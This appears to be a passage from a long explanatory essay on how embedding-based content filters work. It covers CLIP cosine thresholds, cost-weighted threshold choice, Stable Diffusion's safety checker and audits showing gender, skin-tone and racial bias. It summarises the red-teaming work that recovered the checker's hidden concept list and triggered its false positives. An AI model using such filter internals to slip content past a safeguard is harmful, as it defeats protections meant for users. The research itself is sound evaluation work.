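Kadadekar compared the two scores on text replies from language models, which people had labelled safe or unsafe. Because a prompt's topic can predict the label, the main comparison used only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe reply. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random safe reply above a random unsafe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across two datasets and four text encoders, with both scores computed on the same embeddings, AUROC ranged from 0.457 to 0.545 for the safe average and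 from 0.588 to 0.738 for the safe-minus-unsafe direction.

The safe average was therefore close to useless on these datasets. On one of them, the length of the reply predicted safety better, with an AUROC of 0.595. On a third dataset, which a panel of language models had labelled, the safe average scored 0.358 to 0.405, clearly worse than guessing. Flipping the sign would help there, but an engineer would have to look at unsafe examples to know that.

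Between 80 and 634 unsafe examples, depending on the dataset, were enough to recover most of the improvement. A random sample of unlabelled items can also serve as the second reference point, because its average lies part of the way towards the unsafe average. But the useful part of the signal shrinks in proportion to the share of unsafe items in the sample. With 5% unsafe, the AUROC fell to within 0.063 of guessing, and many services see a much lower share of harmful pictures.

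These AUROC figures are for text embeddings. The proof covers any embeddings of length 1, including CLIP's image embeddings, but Kadadekar did not measure how well either score works on images.

Zero-shot classification with two labels already uses a difference, such as an image's cosine with "harmless" minus its cosine with "violent". This equals the dot product of the image embedding with the difference between the two text embeddings. The guarantee about averages does not extend to this score, because the embedding of the word "harmless" is not the average embedding of harmless pictures. A filter that compares pictures only with forbidden concepts, as Stable Diffusion's safety checker does, has no second reference point.

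Text encoders can be poor at negation, so "not violent" may be a poor label to pair with "violent". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two long sentences about university grants that differ by two words. Their cosine similarity was 0.96 with the SONAR encoder, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. This is a good reason to test such labels before using them in image filters, but it doesn't prove that they fail there, because SONAR is not CLIP and the word "not" may count for more in a short label.

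### Why a cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning

The remaining choice is the threshold, the score at which the system changes its decision. Software that compares embeddings often uses a fixed threshold, and so do agent systems. The same number may not mean the same thing after someone changes the encoder.

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, tested six text encoders on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or above. A cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of the pairs, depending on the encoder.

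The encoders ranked the pairs in mostly the same order, and their rankings matched the human ranking about equally well, but they spread their scores differently. The formula linking cosine to PMI gives one reason to expect this, since a contrastive model's cosines depend on its temperature and an added constant as well as on what it has learned. The same PMI adds seven times as much to the cosine at a temperature of 0.07 as at 0.01.

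In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) derived a more extreme result for some simple linear models, where training does not determine the cosines and they can take arbitrary values. CLIP's training optimizes the cosines directly, so its scores are unlikely to be arbitrary in this way.

*DataComp* compared two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP, both trained on the same data, on the same collections of captioned images. The average cosine for one collection was 0.306 with the smaller model and 0.268 with the larger, and for another it was 0.262 and 0.198. For the first collection, a threshold of 0.28 would be lenient with the smaller model and strict with the larger one.

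Tacheny's solution is to translate cosines into human ratings. For each encoder, software fits a rising curve to 5,749 pairs that people have rated. The simplest curve is

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where s is the cosine, a stretches the scale and b shifts it. The curve always rises, so it never changes which of two pairs scores higher. Before this step, between 29% and 73% of the pairs that passed a threshold of 0.8 were ones that people had also rated at least 0.8, depending on the encoder. Afterwards the figure was between 79% and 86% for all six.

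The translation worked less well on other people's ratings. On two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, the translated scores were too low, although the six encoders still gave similar scores. Tacheny thinks the instructions are the most likely cause but could not separate their effect from that of the different sentences. In either case, a calibrated score estimates what a particular group of raters would say. To calibrate a score for "violent", somebody has to recruit the raters and give them a written definition of the word.

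### What a threshold weighs

Calibration doesn't determine where to set the threshold. Agarwal and colleagues tested CLIP at two thresholds on official photographs of members of the US Congress, using a list of 300 occupations. At 4% probability, the top labels were "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, CLIP also returned "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A lower threshold misses fewer correct labels but returns more incorrect ones.

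Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of trade-off since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should be more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of making such a mistake inductive risk.

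For a filter, the argument can be put as a formula. Let p be the probability that a picture is harmful, F the cost of hiding a harmless picture and M the cost of showing a harmful one. Hiding the picture has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and showing it has an expected cost of pM. Hiding is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If showing a harmful picture is nine times as bad as hiding a harmless one, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. For example, if 1,000 pictures each have a 20% chance of being harmful, the expected numbers are 200 harmful and 800 harmless. With a penalty of 9 for each harmful picture shown and 1 for each harmless picture hidden, showing them all has an expected penalty of 200 × 9 = 1,800 and hiding them all has one of 800, so the filter should hide them even though most are harmless.

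A children's app might well weigh the two errors this way. An archive of war photography might reverse the weights, which gives a threshold of 0.9. The errors also affect different people: a miss harms the user who sees something horrible, and a false flag harms the photographer whose work disappears. The operator who picks the threshold may not be harmed by either.

The formula needs a true probability, and CLIP's output isn't one, partly because it doesn't account for how common harmful pictures are on a given service. Suppose a certain score is 20 times as common among violent pictures as among harmless ones. On a forum where one picture in ten is violent, a picture with that score has a 69% chance of being violent. On a family photo service where the rate is one in a thousand, the chance is 2%. With a threshold of 0.1, the forum should hide the picture and the photo service should show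 it, even though both use the same encoder and give the same weight to each kind of error.

Kadadekar's results provide measured error rates for a calculation, though again on text. With one of the encoders, using the safe-minus-unsafe direction and a strict threshold let through 5.2% of unsafe replies and 17.0% of safe ones. A looser threshold raised these rates to 9.0% and 25.0%. The table applies the rates to 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe replies. Its last three columns give the weighted total of errors, with each miss counting as one, three or nine false flags.

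| Policy | Unsafe shown | Safe hidden | Equal costs | Miss 3 times as bad | Miss 9 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Looser threshold | 90 | 750 | 840 | 1,020 | 1,560 |
| Strict threshold | 52 | 830 | 882 | 986 | 1,298 |
| Hide everything | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The best policy is different in each of the three columns. When a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the looser threshold is best. When a miss is three times as bad, the strict threshold is best, but by a margin too small to rely on. When it is nine times as bad, hiding everything is better than using either threshold. If only 1% of the replies were unsafe, showing everything would be best in all three columns. An AUROC above 0.5 is therefore not enough to make a filter useful, because its usefulness also depends on how bad each kind of error is and how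 much harmful material there is.

### Whether a filter could just report probabilities

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists' job is to report how probable a hypothesis is, not to accept or reject it, and to leave the decision to whoever has to act. One batch of polio vaccine might go to a doctor treating a child or to a vet treating a monkey. No single verdict from the laboratory would suit both, because they need different levels of certainty that the batch is safe.

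This is sensible advice for companies that supply encoders. They can publish scores and leave the threshold to each service, which can in turn let its users choose how much to hide. The war archive and the children's app could then use the same model.

The filter itself has to show the picture or hide it, so it needs a threshold. Adding a middle option, such as blurring pictures whose probability is between 0.1 and 0.5, gives it two. Setting a threshold t on a calibrated probability means treating a miss as (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false flag. An engineer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 is therefore treating the two errors as equally bad, even if nobody at the company ever discussed it. A threshold on a raw cosine also trades one error against the other, but the rate is unknown until someone measures the errors.

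Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is right. Heather Douglas took the point further in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether doubtful cases on slides of rat liver were tumours, and they reached different counts from the same slides. Counting doubtful cases as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm, while leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real danger, so the weighing of errors began before anyone calculated a probability.

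People who label pictures for a filter are in the same position. If their instructions tell them to mark doubtful cases as violent, the software will learn higher probabilities from their labels. They may also disagree even when no evidence is missing. If six out of ten raters call the wrestling photograph violent, a well-calibrated filter will give it a score of about 0.6. That score reflects a division of opinion among people who can all see the picture clearly, and collecting more ratings would measure the division more precisely without moving the score towards 0 or 1. The cost formula treats p as the chance that a picture is harmful, so in a case like this the operator has to decide whose opinion counts before applying the formula.

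## Sexual content: what the filters flag and whom they flag wrongly

The image generator Stable Diffusion has a filter, the safety checker, that relies entirely on reference points and thresholds. Its developers published the reference points as lists of numbers but withheld the words they represent, to spare users from reading explicit terms. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered the words and worked out the procedure from the public code.

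### How the safety checker works

1. The generator finishes a picture, and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder turns it into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. The program computes the picture's cosine with three "special care" embeddings, which stand for "young girl", "young child" and "little girl". Each has its own threshold, between 0.19 and 0.22. If the picture exceeds any of them, the program adds 0.01 to every score in the next step.
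3. The program computes the picture's cosine with 17 forbidden concepts and subtracts each concept's threshold, which lies between 0.18 and 0.22.
4. If any of the 17 results is above zero, the user gets a black image instead of the picture.

Suppose a picture has a cosine of 0.185 with "nude", which has a threshold of 0.19. Its score for "nude" is −0.005, and the filter lets it through. If the picture also has a cosine of 0.21 with "young girl", which has a threshold of 0.20, the filter adds 0.01 to the "nude" score, raising it to 0.005, and blocks the picture.

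Adding even 0.01 makes a difference. A perfectly trained CLIP would score one group's pictures 0.01 higher than another's for similarity to "nude" if that word appeared 2.7 times as often beside the first group's pictures. Sexual words are spread unevenly across the captions in LAION-400M, so pictures of some groups could start closer to the threshold than pictures of others.

The 17 concepts also include no harmless ones, so a closer match with a harmless label can't prevent a picture from being blocked. In OpenAI's test, many children were not labelled "thief" because their pictures matched "child" more closely. The safety checker would block a picture that matched "beach holiday" perfectly if its cosine with "nude" were 0.20.

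Boykis (2022), a software engineer, wrote about the filter blocking a harmless picture of a dolphin and pointed out how much the filter depends on human judgment. According to a comment in the code, raising one number makes the filter stronger but also blocks more benign images. The developers left that number at zero. CompVis, the research group behind the filter, shared it with a description, *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, in which most fields contain only "More information needed".

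The code has outlasted the first Stable Diffusion models. Hugging Face's *safety checker* (2023) is a copy inside an online demo of SDXL, a later model in the series. It confirms that a special care match makes the filter stricter. (The pseudocode that Rando and colleagues printed has the two cases the wrong way round, although their explanation is correct.)

### The 17 concepts

All 17 concepts are sexual, and none concerns violence or gore. Rando and colleagues matched 15 of them exactly by embedding long lists of words and comparing the results with the published numbers. A list LAION had put online confirmed their matches and included the other two.

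Six of the concepts name body parts, and four of those are about breasts or nipples. Another four are warnings and ratings: "nsfw" (not safe for work), "18+", "explicit content" and "uncensored". These words don't describe anything in a picture, so a picture lies near "nsfw" if it resembles pictures that people posted with that warning, for whatever reason.

Warning words such as "nsfw" seem to have caused one set of false alarms. Rando and colleagues generated pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15, although none was explicit. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". The published blocked pictures all exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some also exceeded those for "uncensored" and "18+". Perhaps people often put such warnings on offensive or political material about Trump,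 but outsiders can't check the captions because OpenAI hasn't published its data. The filter also rejected two abstract images, which it matched with "nude" and with a special care concept.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski 2023) studies how to make image generators produce less inappropriate material. The researchers did not measure their results with the checker because it gave too many false positives, but they still thought it suitable for warning users, where a false alarm does less harm.

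Later evidence also suggests that the checker's verdicts often differ from people's. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. The checker's verdicts matched the final labels for 59.0% of the images, compared with 89.2% for a moderation API. The checker's list of concepts doesn't cover violence, so if some of the unsafe images were violent rather than sexual, its score may reflect that omission as well as poor accuracy.

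### An audit on harmless photographs

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, compared three filters that researchers had used to clean datasets or screen generated pictures:

- The first is a convolutional network that doesn't use CLIP. It sorts images into "porn", "sexy", "hentai", "drawings" and "neutral", and Leu and colleagues counted an image as flagged if its "porn" score was above 0.7.
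- LAION's classifier is a small network trained on the CLIP embeddings of about 242,000 images. It gives one score, again with a threshold of 0.7.
- Stable Diffusion's safety checker uses CLIP distances and has no training of its own.

Leu and colleagues ran the filters on photographs from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), which comes from web pages, and MSCOCO, which mostly shows everyday scenes. Annotators had recorded the apparent gender of the people in these pictures, and the audit used only pictures in which everyone had the same label. A control set contained 11,685 photographs without people. They treated every picture as safe, so each flag counts as a false positive.

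| Filter | No people | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.09% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Trained on CLIP embeddings | 0.01% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP distance (safety checker) | 1.1% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Leu and colleagues report a rate of 0.397% for the convolutional network on the control set, but their count of 10 images makes it 0.09%. The trained classifier's rates for women and men in GCC also account for about 39 fewer flags than its reported total. Even if all the missing flags were for images of men, the rate for men would be only 1.2%.

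Most of the women in the flagged pictures were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. There were few men, and many of them looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. To find out which parts of a picture affected its score, Leu and colleagues covered random areas and recorded how the score changed. For the trained classifier, the area that affected the score most was usually a woman's face. In one picture, it was the face of a woman standing beside a man who was showing much more skin.

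The safety checker made a different kind of mistake by flagging sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. Neither of the other filters flagged any of the pictures that showed only food. An image's cosine similarity to a sexual word apparently reflects the shapes in the image as well as its subject.

### Where the gender gap comes from

The trained classifier and the safety checker use the same encoder weights, and Leu and colleagues tested them on the same photographs. In GCC, the trained classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men, while the safety checker flagged them 1.3 times as often. Much of the gender gap therefore seems to come from the trained classifier rather than the raw embedding distances. The two systems also use different thresholds, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

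A classifier can learn such a gap even if all its training examples are correctly labelled. Suppose 90% of the sexual pictures in its training data show women and 10% show men, while 30% of the harmless ones show women and 70% show men. A woman in a picture then triples the odds that it is sexual, and a man divides them by seven. If two pictures are otherwise identical, the odds are 21 times higher for the one showing a woman.

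These figures are invented, and LAION has not explained how it chose its training images. But collections of nudes can be very unbalanced. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) collected 3,173 artworks tagged as nudes on WikiArt for *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, and pictures of women outnumbered pictures of men four to one.

The encoder still plays a part, because the classifier could not use gender if the embeddings did not contain it. The results for skin tone and age in GCC also show that raw distances are not neutral:

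| Filter | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Age 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Trained on CLIP embeddings | 8.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| CLIP distance (safety checker) | 5.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

The safety checker flagged people with lighter skin about three times as often as people with darker skin, a much wider gap than the one between women and men. The lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people may have been photographed in different clothes or settings, and the audit did not control for that.

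In their audit, Leu and colleagues write that the trained classifier flagged children most often and the safety checker flagged people aged 15 to 29 most often, but their table shows the reverse. The safety checker flagged 68 of 745 photographs of children, and the trained classifier flagged 9. They call the high rates for children unexplained. The special care rule is an obvious possible explanation for the safety checker's rate, since it lowers the threshold for flagging pictures that resemble "young child".

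### What the filters miss

The audit did not measure how often the filters missed explicit images, because Leu and colleagues had no reliably labelled set of such images and saw ethical problems in downloading one. A filter that never flagged anything would have come out best in their tables, so the tables alone can't show which filter is better. Misses also have consequences. For example, explicit images remained in CommonPool, a large training dataset, after filtering.

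*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts both kinds of error on about 10,000 images found by searching for unsafe keywords. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that a filter flags.

| Filter | Photographs and other web images | AI-generated images | All sexual-content tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
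| LAION's detector, trained on CLIP embeddings | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet, which doesn't use CLIP | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4V, a general-purpose model | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |

The safety checker did better than the trained detector on both kinds of image, so better accuracy doesn't seem to have offset the gender gap that came with training on CLIP embeddings. But the checker's own scores were lower on generated images, which it exists to screen. These scores also depend on what the researchers considered unsafe. Across all the study's categories, including hate and violence, the three people who labelled the images had an agreement score of only 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement.

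### Sexual associations inside the encoder

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, examined the embeddings directly instead of testing a filter. In psychology, "sexual objectification" means treating a person as a body and disregarding human characteristics such as emotions. They adapted three psychology experiments to nine CLIP models, eight from OpenAI and one trained on LAION-400M.

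The first experiment used photographs of ten women, taken from the waist up. Each woman appears in a black shirt and in a black bra, with the same emotions on her face. For a photograph w, let s(w) be its average cosine with phrases such as "angry woman" minus its average cosine with the same phrases without "angry". Writing X for the photographs with shirts and Y for those with bras, the effect size is

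$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of }s\text{ over all the photographs}}$$

A positive d means the emotion word fits the women better when they are wearing shirts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Another experiment used photographs of scientists, doctors and chief executives, with 20 women and 20 men in each profession. It compared the photographs' similarity to sexual phrases, such as "person to kiss", with their similarity to job titles. A positive d means that the women's pictures are closer to the sexual phrases, relative to the job titles, than the men's are. The table gives the results for three of the models. Its results for emotions come from the photographs with strong expressions. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

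| Model | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Science | Medicine | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 1.09* | 0.95* | 0.22 | 0.60* | 0.37 | 1.03* |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.26 | 0.33 | −1.08* | −0.07 | 1.11* | 0.68* |
| Trained on LAION-400M | 1.37* | 1.61* | 1.26* | 0.62* | 0.86* | 0.89* |
| Models with a significant positive effect | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

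A captioning program that uses CLIP also mentioned the women's emotions less than half as often when the women wore only a bra. Two image generators that rely on CLIP produced sexualised pictures far more often for neutral prompts about girls than for the same prompts about boys.

The emotion results are harder to interpret than the effect sizes suggest. All ten women in the photographs are white. No comparable set of photographs of men exists, so the experiment can't show that CLIP treats women's bare skin differently from men's. Any striking piece of clothing, such as a strange hat, might also move a picture's embedding away from "angry", and the experiment had no control for that.

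The results for professions do compare women with men, but s is a difference between two averages. Female doctors could score higher because their pictures lie closer to "person to kiss" or because men's pictures lie closer to "surgeon". Only the first difference would affect a filter that compares pictures with sexual words alone. This may partly explain why ViT-L/14, the safety checker's own encoder, has an effect of 1.11 for medicine while the checker flags women only slightly more often than men. The effect size is also relative to the spread within one set of photographs, so it can't be converted into a distance from a threshold such as 0.19.

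Similar associations can change what generators produce. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited reward models, which score generated pictures for qualities such as how much people would like them. One of these, PickScore, is a CLIP-based model further trained on users' choices between pictures. To raise a picture's score, the researchers kept the prompt and generator fixed and repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which the picture starts.

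Optimising pictures to raise their PickScore increased the share that an NSFW classifier flagged by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. Classifier bias could explain some of the difference, but a separate measure, bare skin as a share of the visible person, also increased 2.3 times as much for female subjects. A service that optimises pictures this way and then runs an NSFW filter would make pictures of women more sexual and then delete more of them.

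### Art, swimwear, breastfeeding and babies

Some of the results in these studies count as errors only if you share the researchers' view of what a filter should allow. Qu and colleagues judge a picture by its content whatever its style, so they count a painted nude that passes a filter as a miss. But Riccio and colleagues count a blocked one as a false positive, because they think platforms shouldn't censor artistic nudity.

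Riccio and colleagues tested three classifiers that don't use CLIP. The test images were the WikiArt nudes, 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had removed, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of the removed artworks and between 7.4% and 35.8% of the WikiArt nudes. The classifier that flagged the fewest artworks also missed 28% of the pornography, so it was more permissive in general rather than better at recognising art. All three flagged 11 of the 53 nudes by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani.

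Further training on art and pornography didn't solve the problem. Afterwards, each classifier still flagged about 40% of the removed artworks.

Zero-shot classification with CLIP did better on art. Riccio and colleagues wrote five labels for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", then classified each picture by a vote among the labels, weighted by their similarity to the picture. This method let through 84.7% of the removed artworks and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes. It caught 82.8% of the pornography, compared with about 95% for the two stricter classifiers. The pornography it missed mostly showed women in refined poses and lighting. The labels seem to have worked partly as a test of style, which would favour a polished pornographic photograph over an artwork that looks like a snapshot.

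Pictures of people in swimwear often fall between harmless and pornographic. The convolutional network in the audit by Leu and colleagues has a "sexy" category for such pictures, but the audit counted only "porn" as a flag, which helps to explain the network's low rates. When Wolfe and colleagues measured the output of image generators, they used a detector with the same five categories but counted "sexy" as sexualised, so the two studies could treat the same beach photograph differently. The safety checker has no concept for swimwear, so whether it flags a picture of someone in a bikini depends on how close the picture is to words like "nude" and "uncensored".

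None of these studies gives a separate error rate for breastfeeding. The safety checker's design suggests it would handle such pictures badly. Its list contains "naked breast" and "areola" but no concept related to feeding a baby that would make a flag less likely, and the baby could trigger the special care rule, which makes the filter stricter.

Babies without clothes are the one contested case where the developers clearly chose to be strict. LAION's list of 17 concepts includes "naked child", and the special care rule adds to its effect. Leu and colleagues found that many of the pictures of children flagged by all three filters showed babies who were naked or in nappies. This strictness is easy to defend for an image generator, because blocking a harmless picture of a baby inconveniences the user very little, and showing a sexual picture of a child is far worse. But a family photo service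 using the same filter would hide parents' pictures of their own children in the bath.

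## Violence, crime and hate: meanings that depend on context and culture

CLIP gives a photograph of a beating the same embedding whether it is used as a boast, a news report or evidence in a trial. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which uses CLIP, could have included "violence" in its list of sexual concepts, but it still could not have distinguished these uses. Q16, another classifier built on CLIP, covers a wider range of content than the checker by learning from people's moral ratings of pictures.

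### How Q16 works

*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) takes its title from a questionnaire for documenting datasets. Question 16 asks whether any of the data might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting first used ordinary zero-shot classification, comparing pictures with the sentences "This image is about something positive" and "This image is about something negative". This worked about as well as training a classifier on the features of an older image network, but they suspected that other reference points would work better, so they tuned the sentence embeddings. For each rated picture in the training set, the program shifts the two embeddings slightly to raise the probability of the label that people gave the picture. The encoders stay unchanged.

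With 60 rated pictures, accuracy exceeded 90%. With about 1,500, it reached 96.3%.

The tuned embeddings no longer correspond to any sentence, so nobody can read Q16's definition of "inappropriate" in words. The verdict depends only on the difference between the two cosines, which makes Q16 equivalent to a small classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings. Training started from the embeddings of the original sentences and adjusted them to fit the ratings.

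### Who rated the pictures

The ratings come from a psychology project, *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*. Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) asked 476 people, about 90% of them in the United States and the rest in India, to search Flickr and Wikimedia Commons for pictures of ideas such as "cruelty", "theft" and "politeness". A different group of 2,716 people then rated 2,941 of the pictures. Of these raters, 1,812 were online workers in the United States and 904 were psychology undergraduates at the University of Melbourne, whose average age was 19.

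The raters scored what each picture portrays from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"). Crone and colleagues made sure that each picture had ratings from American liberals, conservatives and people with other views. Agreement between individual raters was only "fair" by a common rule of thumb, and much of the variation in ratings came from something other than the picture. The average of about 35 ratings was much more stable. It is a good estimate of this pool's average view, but it doesn't show how much the raters disagree.

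The 96.3% figure also leaves out the difficult cases. Schramowski and colleagues treated the 962 pictures with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and the 712 above 3.5 as acceptable. The other 1,267 pictures, 43% of the database, had ratings in between and weren't used for training or testing. The photograph of two wrestlers might well have been among them, and a filter on a real service has to classify such pictures too.

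### Blameworthy, unpleasant and violent

A picture can show violence that many people would not consider blameworthy, such as a boxing match. It can also show theft or discrimination without violence. Crone and colleagues note that many people judge self-defence differently from an unprovoked assault, even if the suffering is similar. A classifier trained on their ratings therefore has a different target from a detector of blood, weapons or fighting.

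Q16 seems to have learned something different again. Schramowski and colleagues ran a version of it on ImageNet, using only pictures rated below 1.5 as its bad examples. It flagged 40,501 of 1.33 million pictures, or 3%. It flagged gas masks most often (797 pictures), followed by guillotines (783) and revolvers (725). ImageNet has about 1,330 pictures per category, so Q16 flagged roughly 60% of the gas masks. It also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders.

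The classifier flagged spiders, even though they aren't immoral. It probably learned a mixture of "blameworthy", "frightening" and "unpleasant", because those qualities tend to occur together in the rated pictures. It also flagged swastikas, Ku Klux Klan robes, raised middle fingers, burning buildings, dead animals and nudity. One score covers all of these, so an operator can't adjust the threshold to hide gore but keep spiders.

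In OpenImages, a collection of 1.74 million training pictures, Q16 flagged some pictures that a captioning program described as zombies. Some of these were false alarms that showed costumes and make-up, while others showed real injuries. Q16 also flagged a picture of American soldiers posing with dead bodies during the Iraq War, from the Abu Ghraib prison scandal. Human annotators had already labelled this picture "person", "man", "clothing" and "human face".

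The soldiers posed for such photographs, which later became evidence against them. The pixels, and therefore the embedding, were the same in both uses. Schramowski and colleagues advise dataset makers to inspect and describe the flagged pictures instead of deleting them automatically. They also warn that Q16 may mainly reflect the moral views of its raters.

### Which faces lie near "terrorist"

A judgment about crime can enter a filter through moral ratings or through associations between crime words and people's appearance. These associations can affect the result even when the picture shows no crime. OpenAI's 2021 test measured these associations by forcing CLIP to give every face a label. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, instead ranked faces by their similarity to each word, so that the words didn't compete with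 one another.

The So-B-IT list contains 374 words in ten categories, including criminal justice, religion, behaviour and occupation. The researchers took words from earlier studies and added about 40% of those suggested by GPT-3.5. They acknowledge that the selection has a Western slant. For each word, they wrote a short caption, such as "a photo of a terrorist", and used four versions of CLIP to retrieve the 100 closest faces from FairFace.

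The results for "terrorist" were mostly Middle Eastern men. Hamidieh and colleagues measured the association over all the faces with an effect size like the one Wolfe and colleagues used, which compares one group's average cosine with everyone else's. For each group, the table gives the crime and justice word with the highest effect size in a large CLIP model trained on LAION-2B.

| Group | Closest word | Effect size |
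|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | terrorist | 1.05 |
| East Asian | abnormal | 0.40 |
| Black | felon | 0.37 |
| White | psychopath | 0.32 |
| Latino | gang-related | 0.20 |

Only "terrorist" has a large effect by the usual convention. The other effects are small, and every group would have a closest word even if the associations were negligible. For women, that word was "abnormal", with an effect size of 0.02, which is practically zero.

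Small differences in groups' average scores can produce very uneven search results. Suppose the scores of seven equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, and a search returns the 100 highest-scoring faces out of 100,000. If one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher than the others', that group supplies about 30% of the results instead of 14%. If the difference is 1.05 standard deviations, it supplies more than 80%. A filter with a very strict threshold could flag groups just as unevenly, because it also acts only on extreme scores.

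The result for "terrorist" fits a pattern in LAION-400M, where people who look Middle Eastern are over-represented beside crime words. Hamidieh and colleagues checked captions only for occupations, such as "nurse" and "maid", so they did not trace "terrorist" back to them.

Of the four models, the LAION-2B model had the most even results by race when averaged over all the words. But Birhane and colleagues found that a model trained on the English part of the same data labelled most portraits of Black men "criminal". An average over hundreds of words can hide a strong association with one of them.

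One of the four models had received extra training to reduce gender bias. It had the least gender bias but the most racial bias, so someone who checked only gender would have missed the racial bias. It placed "terrorist" even closer to Middle Eastern men than OpenAI's original model did. The two models also divide pictures into patches of different sizes, so the extra training may not explain the whole difference.

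### Pointing at "the criminal"

Some newer systems take a picture and a phrase and mark the part of the picture that the phrase describes. One of these, SteerViT, feeds the phrase into selected layers of an otherwise unchanged image encoder and produces a heatmap. Unlike CLIP, it does not compare two embeddings, so evidence about it is only indirectly relevant to CLIP filters.

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* tested SteerViT on pictures of four people arranged in a two-by-two grid, using phrases such as "the criminal" that nothing in the pictures justified applying to anyone. The researchers rotated the people through all four positions to cancel any preference for a corner. They counted how often the hottest area fell on the Black person for crime words and subtracted the count for occupations, because the hottest area already favoured the Black person to some extent for job titles.

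| Pictures | Extra selections of the Black person, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialCounterfactuals: synthetic people, identical except for apparent race | 9.2 | 1.1 to 17.2 |
| FairFace: real faces | 4.7 | 1.7 to 8.0 |
| PHASE: 1,026 ordinary photographs with several people | 2.6 | 1.9 to 3.3 |

A third set of grids, made from a collection of synthetic pictures called PAIRS, showed an effect of 5.0 points. All these effects are in the same direction, but the effect on ordinary photographs is small. The first two intervals are wide partly because they allow for a different choice of words as well as different pictures.

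The wording makes a large difference. SteerViT selected the Black person 25 points more often with "a suspicious person" than with "a person", but 1.6 points less often with "find suspicious person" than with "find person".

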